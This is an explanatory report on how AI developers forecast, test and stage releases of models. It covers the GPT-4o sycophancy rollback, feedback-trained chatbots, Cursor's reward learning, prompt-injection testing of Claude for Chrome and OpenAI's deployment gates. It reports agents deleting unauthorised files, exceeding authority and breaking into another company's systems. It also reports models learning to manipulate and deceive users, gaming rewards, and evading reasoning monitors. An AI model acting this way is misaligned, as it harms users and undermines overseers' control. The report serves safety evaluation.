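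The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol also predicted that Sol would more often take serious actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, and OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when its employees used the model. During this use, one user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them and deleted work on three others without asking. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that such behaviour was still rare and advising users to supervise long coding tasks.

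For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation covered more than 54,000 coding tasks and raised about half as many serious warnings as for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI cautions in the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

### Public chats and outside audits

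Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's user data, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. In 2023 and 2024, its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who explicitly agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answered 100,000 of these conversations.

The WildChat simulation had an average error of a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. In 63.9% of comparisons between two models, it correctly predicted which would have the lower rate of a given failure. That is better than chance, but not good enough to choose between two similar models. An outside auditor could still use the simulation to find out roughly which failures are common.

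*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Testing GPT-5.1 on WildChat conversations revealed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the conversations are years older than the behaviour. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The errors were much larger for six categories related to agents and tools, probably because WildChat has few such tasks. About two thirds of WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

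Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a model meant to mislead. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Sheahan and Carroll then ranked 15 models from four companies using 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulating high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary chats may reveal something about behaviour in high-stakes situations, or that both rankings may mainly reflect general quality. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI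 models. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### Whose conversations, and who grades them

OpenAI used only conversations from people whose settings allow it to use their data to improve its models, and software removed names and other identifying details beforehand. This is weaker consent than WildChat's, because users permitted model improvement in general rather than agreeing to this particular use. Removing details can also distort the results. In its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI suspects that this step made some replies appear to contain fabricated facts when they did not.

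The main experiments also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and all products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. The shop's refund agent would be one of those products, so the published rates are weak evidence of how it would behave. The shop would need to run the method on its own conversations.

Each simulation stops after one reply. Suppose a customer asks for a forbidden refund, the old agent refuses and the customer gives up. If the new agent hesitates, a real customer might push harder and get the money, but the simulation ends before that can happen. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. They warn, however, that people may use a more capable model in ways that don't appear in old conversations. The method also doesn't measure whether users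 would like the new replies, which requires live ratings.

The grader's mistakes are harder to notice because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a failure occurs in 2 of 100,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags another 10, giving a measured rate of 12 per 100,000. If the next model fails twice as often, the measured rate rises only to 14. A forecast of 14 would match the measured outcome but hide the doubling in actual failures.

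OpenAI's tests of its monitor for coding agents show that it can underrate failures its instructions don't describe. The monitor detected 97.6% of serious cases in a set of 21 real transcripts that people had labelled. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions to imitate a new kind of failure. The monitor still detected nearly all the serious cases, but rated fewer than half of them as serious. At the time, human reviewers mainly read cases rated as serious.

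Monitors that read a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. In a summary quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading such monitoring in some tests. Replaying real conversations removes some of the clues that a model is being tested, but it doesn't help if the reasoning the grader reads is no longer reliable.

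Finally, a forecast can be checked only if the method stays the same until the real rates are known. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026 but had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not fairly compare them with the real rates. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast a 40% increase in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and judged that the model still met its standard. It did not say what rate would have been too high. To use the method to decide whether to release a model, a developer would have to set that limit before seeing the forecast.

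## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user feedback misled

Replaying old conversations can't show how people would react to a new model's replies. OpenAI collects such reactions from ChatGPT's users, who can mark any reply with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In April 2025, it used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. It released the update largely because users in a small trial had liked it, then withdrew it days later because the model had become sycophantic.

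Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as endorsing a false belief the user has signalled. Sycophancy in this sense is easier to measure, because a tester can ask the same question with and without the user's opinion. The definition also excludes mistakes the model would have made anyway. The GPT-4o update had a broader problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

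### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. It often tests many small training changes separately and then combines them into such an update. The April changes concerned user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same model trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed.

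The finished update went through several checks. One was an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, others keep the old one, and the developer compares the two groups:

| Check | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide | Did not block the release |
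| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers had not named sycophancy either, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to trust the good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

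Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure could affect many people.

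In that first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. Its longer account of 2 May promised changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when the A/B tests look good.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and sycophancy tests become part of the process.
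- Some updates will go first to volunteers, much like the pilots with selected users that other products have had.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

### Ratings as reward, as release test or as both

A developer can use ratings as a reward, which changes the model, or as a release test, which only helps decide whether to release it. Using them for both makes the test less independent.

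Suppose that a model can give two answers to the same question. Answer A has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5. Answer B flatters the user and has a quality of 0.6 and an approval of 0.9. The training reward is

score = quality + w × approval

where w is the weight on approval. The scores are 0.8 + 0.5w for A and 0.6 + 0.9w for B, so B wins once 0.4w is greater than 0.2, or w > 0.5:

| Weight w | Score of A | Score of B | Answer that training favours |
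|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | A |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Tie |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.50 | B |

In the same example, changes that are harmless separately can do damage together, as OpenAI suspects happened. With a weight of 1 on quality and 0.3 on approval, A wins. Raising the approval weight to 0.4 leaves A ahead, by 1.00 to 0.96. Lowering the quality weight to 0.7 instead also leaves A ahead, by 0.71 to 0.69. With both changes, B wins by 0.78 to 0.76. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

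Suppose the developer tests the new model, which gives answer B, against the old one, which gives answer A, and releases whichever gets more approval. B wins by 0.9 to 0.5. This confirms that training raised approval, but the test doesn't measure quality, so it can't show that quality fell. The shop's refund agent could fail in the same way. If customers give good ratings to promises of a refund, training on ratings will produce more such promises, including forbidden ones, and the trial will then show higher ratings.

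A trial with new users is still a partly independent check. It can reveal that a reward model mispredicted what users like, but not that users like something that is bad for them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe a trial that revealed such an error in *CharacterFlywheel*. They developed 15 versions of a model for Meta's social chatbots, using preferences from trained annotators as the main reward. A reward model based on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. But the win rate on internal conversations was only 43.7%, and in a week-long A/B test with real users, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9%.

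After this, the team treated win rates above 65% as a warning of overfitting, and the next versions improved engagement again. But engagement was also the training goal, and a version that kept people talking by flattering them would have succeeded in the same A/B test.

### What simulated users taught a model in 2024

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how much worse than flattery the results of training on user feedback could get. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models estimated how those users would rate its replies, and it trained on those ratings. The training method was similar to DPO but needed only single replies marked good or bad, like the data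 from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Supporting the user's wish to do something harmful | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a trip | Hiding the fact that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user trying it and having a good experience at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
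| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well, except in some of its advice on risky actions. The harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds.

At first, every simulated user was susceptible, meaning they could rate harmful replies highly. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by reducing the share of susceptible users, to as low as 2%. The descriptions of these users contained hints of their susceptibility, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in susceptible users and to give everyone else appropriate advice.

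This would be hard to notice in a trial. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing no susceptible user (0.98¹⁰⁰). An A/B test would probably show a slight improvement, because most users' ratings would stay the same and the susceptible users would be happier.

One of the two main remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also improved the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks, which could give a developer false confidence. The benchmarks were already poor at detecting the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on sycophancy or toxicity than the original.

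The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model trained on them. This often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter was worse at catching this subtler tactic.

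Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The experiments show that if some users reward harmful replies, a model can learn to identify those users during training, and that obvious safeguards may not prevent it. They don't estimate how often this happens in real products, because no real people took part and the researchers chose settings in which they expected bad behaviour to earn good ratings.

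### Evidence from real users since 2024

Experiments confirm that people tend to reward sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality than other replies, in hypothetical cases and in live conversations.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured what happens when a developer trains on real reactions. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can respond to a message with a heart, called a Love reaction, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these reactions. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with different weights on that reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared them in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each:

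| Weight on Love reactions | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version that gave hearts the most weight learned to say goodbye for no reason, sometimes in every reply. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to flattery. The estimate for the middle version is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%.

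Han and colleagues also propose using the same reward model as a release test. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. This is good evidence that it can predict those reactions, but the ten versions had not been trained directly on its scores. The version with the highest weight would have passed the test easily, despite being less helpful. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using the reward model only alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

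Their training method had the chatbot write four replies to each prompt and learn from the highest-scoring one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes how choosing from more replies favors those the reward model scores highly more strongly. Suppose that 10% of a model's replies are flattering and the reward model always scores those highest. The chance of choosing a flattering reply is then 10% with one reply per prompt, 34% with four and 81% with 16 (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A slight bias in the ratings can therefore have a large effect on the model.

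Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) after the GPT-4o rollback said there was no easy fix and that the problem affected the whole industry. One possible approach is to reward something other than approval. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tests a method called Bayesian Truth Serum on a model with three billion parameters. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted, as well as accurate predictions of how common each answer will be. With both rewards, a measure of sycophancy fell by 0.19, and accuracy when a user's statement was present rose by 0.13. With only the reward for surprisingly common answers, sycophancy rose by 0.24 under the ordinary prompt. The prediction reward alone worked nearly as well as the full method, and the researchers can't explain why, since that reward doesn't depend on the model's answer.

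### Cursor: training on accepted code

User feedback is more reliable when people can judge a result immediately. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, so the company gets a great deal of feedback without asking for ratings.

Cursor wanted Tab to make a suggestion only if the programmer had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of the reward, which Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

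expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model therefore can't increase its reward by showing the programmer lots of guesses. The actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and possible jumps to other parts of the code.

The training calculation requires feedback on the model's current behaviour, but after each update, the earlier acceptances and rejections apply to an older version's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions to it and trains again, in a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Recent data also helped in Nie and colleagues' work, where training on prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones raised their measure of engagement among active users by 10.6%.

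Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the benefit came from leaving out suggestions they would have rejected. Cursor measured this itself and did not publish the underlying rates. The reward was also based on acceptance, so we can't tell from this result whether the accepted code was better.

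Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports signals that take longer to appear than a click. In A/B tests, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, but it runs separate tests before each release.

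Composer still found ways to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed this when the rate of edits fell sharply, and changed the reward.

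Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulation, because users are trying to get something done. This is plausible for code that visibly fails. They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want. With GPT-4o, people seemed to like the replies, and the harm was harder for them to see.

### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
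|---|---|---|
| Immediate approval | Whether the user likes a reply | Errors the user can't see, and harmful flattery |
| Later correction | Whether the result was still useful after the user tried it | Errors that nobody notices |
| Continued use | Whether people want to come back | Whether they come back because it helps them or because they depend on it |
| Complaints | Unexpected failures, in the user's own words | People who leave silently, or who are pleased with harmful advice |
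| Expert review | Problems that nobody has measured, including ones that users enjoy | Rare failures, because experts read few conversations |

For the refund agent, later correction might mean that staff reverse a decision or the customer contacts the shop again about the same order. This would expose a false promise that had earned a good rating. Such corrections arrive later than ratings, however, and it may be unclear which of the agent's replies caused the problem.

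Continued use also takes longer to measure than a thumbs up, but it isn't necessarily a better guide to users' interests. Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The two signals are somewhat correlated, but a chatbot that encourages dependence could raise both. OpenAI's promise to give long-term satisfaction more weight will therefore help only if the company measures more than whether people return.

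In March 2025, the month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from users about incredible conversations with ChatGPT. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) recounts that these users felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Software that sorted messages by sentiment would have counted the emails as praise, and it took a human reader to recognize them as a warning.

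The New York Times later identified nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in which nine people were hospitalised and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. The figures don't show how many of these crises, if any, involved the April update.

Expert review came closest to catching the problem before release, but the testers' impressions were too vague to outweigh the quantitative results. OpenAI now says it will block a release over such concerns, but it doesn't say how strong they must be. A developer can also follow up a vague impression with measurements. After testers said the model felt off, OpenAI could have compared how the old and new versions answered the same questions with and without a user's opinion, or checked replies to past conversations for flattery, before giving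 the update to anyone outside the company.

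## Releasing to more people in steps: Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's 2026 models

OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update on a small share of users before releasing it, but it mostly measured whether they liked the replies. In August 2025, Anthropic gave its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers so that it could learn from their use and fix problems before offering the agent more widely. OpenAI uses a series of safety reviews to decide who may use each of its 2026 models and what the model may access. These reviews rely mainly on tests and monitoring rather than evidence from early users, and the limits on access reduce the damage if the tests and monitoring miss something.

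### 1,000 users and 123 test cases

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It can use any account the user is logged in to, so a prompt injection in an email or on a web page can make Claude use those accounts to harm the user.

Anthropic's staff used early versions of Claude for Chrome to schedule meetings, draft emails and file expense reports. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes how the company also tested the agent by attacking it. In one test, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for the inbox to be cleared out, and Claude deleted the user's emails without checking first.

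The main test had 123 cases from 29 attack scenarios, with the agent in an autonomous mode that needs few confirmations from the user. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time before Anthropic added its new safeguards and 11.2% afterwards. The safeguards included better standing instructions for the model and a block on some kinds of websites, such as financial services sites. Anthropic had also begun testing classifiers, models that flag suspicious text or actions.

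A rate of 23.6% matches 29 successes in 123 cases, but no whole number out of 123 gives 11.2%. Anthropic probably ran some cases more than once or left some out. A separate test used four kinds of browser-specific attack, such as invisible form fields. In that test, the safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. Anthropic doesn't give the number of attempts, and 35.7% could mean as few as five successes in 14. If so, the true rate with the safeguards could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

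Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release such an agent without completely reliable protection. He also pointed out that Anthropic didn't recommend the autonomous mode. By default, users decide which sites Claude may visit, and Claude asks before it publishes, buys or shares personal data. The 11.2% therefore leaves out much of the protection that pilot users had. It also applies only when Claude encounters an attack, and Anthropic's test can't measure how often that happens.

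For the pilot, Anthropic looked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and who didn't use their computers for anything safety-critical. It advised them to start with sites they trusted and to avoid financial, legal and medical information.

### Two expansions and two harder tests

In November 2025, Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. By August 2026, it was available on every paid plan, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

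| Time | Who could use it | Attack success with the latest safeguards | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% | 123 cases |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with the model Opus 4.5 | About 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per rate |
| By August 2026 | All paid plans | 0% with Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, 0.3% with Fable 5 | Anthropic gives no number |

The rates look like steady progress toward zero, but each comes from a different test. For the November test, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. It tried the attacker on four models:

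| Model | No safeguards | August safeguards | November safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The August safeguards halved the attack success rate in the August test. Against the new attacker, they reduced it by at most 22%, and by only 5% for Opus 4.5. So a good part of the August improvement seems specific to the attacks Anthropic had tried at the time.

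The same thing happened to the November safeguards. By 2026, none of the attacks in Anthropic's original evaluation worked on its newest models, even without extra safeguards, so Anthropic replaced that evaluation with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. These attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 16.7% with the strongest safeguards of November 2025. The 16.7% rate was about 12 times the earlier 1.4%, which had helped to justify offering the agent to all Max subscribers.

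Part of that difference may come from changes in the method, since Anthropic switched to a more capable grader and let Opus 4.5 reason before acting, which it hadn't done in November. Still, two successive sets of safeguards did much worse on the next test than on their original one, which is a reason to expect that the latest scores of zero won't hold against the next set of attacks either.

The newest models are more robust, however. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 3.8% of the time on the same evaluation that gave 17.6% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic then adds detectors that scan web content for attacks, and a classifier that compares each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out. With both in place, only Fable 5 had any failures, and Anthropic reviewed these by hand and found none serious. Anthropic's help page gives an attack success rate below 0.08% for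 another model, Opus 4.8, but that figure is for known techniques.

Anthropic changed what the agent may do as well as who may use it. Claude can now act without asking for approval each time, because the classifier approves actions it labels safe. Users can switch this off. In 2025, Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence. With users approving fewer actions, the general release relies more on the model and the classifier than the pilot did.

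### What the pilot users contributed

Anthropic expected the pilot to show how people browse and how attacks appear outside its tests. It planned to use such examples to improve its classifiers and train later models. By 2026, it was training Claude on a growing library of attacks from three sources, including monitoring of real use.

None of the three announcements gives the number of attacks pilot users faced, the number that succeeded, or the share of the library that came from them. In November, Anthropic attributed its progress to training, better classifiers and expert red-teaming. The pilot may have contributed a lot, especially to ordinary reliability, but the published success rates all come from Anthropic's own tests.

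If the shop tried its refund agent on 300 customers, it could publish how many conversations contained an attempted trick, how many tricks worked, and how often staff overruled the agent. Without such figures, outsiders who wanted to copy the method couldn't tell whether the pilot had improved the agent or the agent had improved for another reason.

Some weaknesses are in the software around the model. VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks* reports that researchers at the security company Koi found a way to inject instructions into the extension without the user clicking anything. The extension, whose store page listed three million users, had accepted messages from too wide a range of web addresses. Anthropic narrowed the range, and another company fixed a related flaw in February 2026. Testing how well Claude recognises malicious text would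 not have exposed this flaw.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post of 18 November, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. To move to the next stage, both the model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review. A detailed Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), explains what changes at each step:

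| Stage | What the model can reach | Evidence needed to enter | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers | Safety documentation, as an aim | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages on Slack, source code and internal systems | Tests of alignment and monitorability, including replays of past coding tasks | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
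| External deployment | Whatever users connect it to | More safety tests, new automated attacks and a review of warnings from internal use | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Alignment here means the model behaves as its developer intends. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves the plan out.

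At the first gate, the model still has few users, but it leaves its isolated environment and can affect the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. OpenAI therefore applies the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons as it does for the public. It also monitors everything the model does, looking especially for attempts to send confidential data outside the company. Staff who use the coding agent Codex normally have to turn on a tool that checks risky actions.

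At the second gate, users and tasks become more varied, and some users will try to misuse the model. OpenAI also brings in outside testers for its most capable models. Internal deployment serves as a kind of pilot, since how the model behaves when employees use it is part of the evidence for release. After release, investigators can combine information from several accounts to find misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

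In July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* presents this as evidence that models can do harm long before release. Controls that apply only to public access come too late to prevent such harm. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

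At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the judgement made at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. For severe risks, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* states that leadership can reject the recommendation.

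That framework also sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards during development too.

### GPT-5.6: a preview that the government requested

OpenAI published the three-stage scheme after releasing GPT-5.6, but the model's history fits it fairly well. During research, GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and during internal deployment, employees used Sol for coding. External deployment had two steps. OpenAI gave around 20 companies access on 26 June 2026 and expected to add more the following week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public release followed on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6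 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

The US government requested the preview. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, cited security concerns and asked OpenAI to start with a small group while the administration worked out how to test new models. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

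Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. However, the government had recently forced OpenAI's rival Anthropic to take models offline, so refusing would have carried an obvious risk. Axios reported that the government had approved the partners, while OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating.

OpenAI's stated reasons had little to do with learning from users. In its launch post, quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, the company said it had already spent several weeks looking for weaknesses and strengthening the system against real attacks. According to The Information, Altman told staff that the preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. That would be a reason to satisfy the government's request even if the partners discovered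 nothing.

The known evidence on GPT-5.6's safety also comes from GPT-Red, replayed tasks, employees' use and later attacks by outside researchers. Showing that the preview itself improved the decision would require separate evidence from the 20 companies, such as a failure that a partner found first or a safeguard that OpenAI changed between 26 June and 9 July because of a partner's report.

Even a carefully monitored preview could have answered only some questions. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* explains that partners had access through Codex and the API, with ChatGPT to follow. Partners could have found bugs, needless refusals and failures in long coding tasks, but they could hardly have shown how the model treats a distressed person in ChatGPT, or how it holds up when someone trains an attacker against it, as Yin and colleagues later did.

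### GPT-6.1 Astra stops at the last gate

GPT-6.1 Astra did not pass the safety checks for public release. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped plans to release it publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in a November post that it held the model back because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards.

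A small public release is a poor substitute for waiting when the risk is this kind of failure. A pilot limits the number of users, but one user's agent can still delete someone else's files or enter a system without permission. The shop can cap refunds at £20 because every refund goes through its payment system, but OpenAI has no comparable cap on everything a coding agent might touch.

The decision is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol a few months earlier. OpenAI accepted an increase in serious actions that users would object to in that model, because such actions were still rare. GPT-6.1 Astra may have exceeded its authority more often, or its greater abilities may have made each violation more dangerous. OpenAI may also have applied a stricter standard, since it says it has strengthened its alignment requirements since July. Without a published limit and a rate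 for each model, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

### What a small release can and can't find

Anthropic justifies pilots by arguing that staff can't reproduce all the requests people make, the sites they visit or the ways attacks appear. If 1,000 people use an agent, someone will soon try a task that no tester thought of, and the developer can fix any problem this reveals while few people are exposed to it.

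This works best for common problems. Attacks are different, because the number of successful ones depends on how often users meet them:

expected successful attacks = tasks × share of tasks that meet an attack × attack success rate

Suppose that each of the 1,000 pilot users gives Claude one task a day for 30 days, and that one task in 10,000 meets an attack. Both the task rate and the attack rate are invented. The 30,000 tasks would meet about three attacks. At a success rate of 11.2%, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.34, and the chance of seeing none is about 71%. So the pilot would probably look safe, even though roughly one attack in nine works.

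With three million users at the same pace, the agent would encounter about 300 attacks a day, and about 34 would succeed. At Fable 5's rate of 0.3%, about one would succeed. The share of tasks that encounter an attack would probably rise too, because attackers have much more reason to target three million users than 1,000 scattered across the web.

The choice of testers and sites makes the pilot look even safer. Anthropic wanted trusted testers and asked them to avoid the sites where an attacker had most to gain. OpenAI's 20 partners were companies that had some standing with OpenAI and the government. These choices protect people, but they also remove many of the situations in which the system is likely to fail. Testing with OpenAI's employees has the same limitation, since they know more about the model than most customers do.

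Both developers use red-teaming to make up for this. Claude faced an attack in every case of the Chrome test, so Anthropic could estimate how often attacks succeed without waiting for real ones. Anthropic can then combine that estimate with the pilot's evidence on how often users encounter attacks, which is more informative than either alone if the red team is as skilled as the people who will attack the released product. The two harder tests of Claude for Chrome show how difficult it is to be sure that the red team is that skilled.

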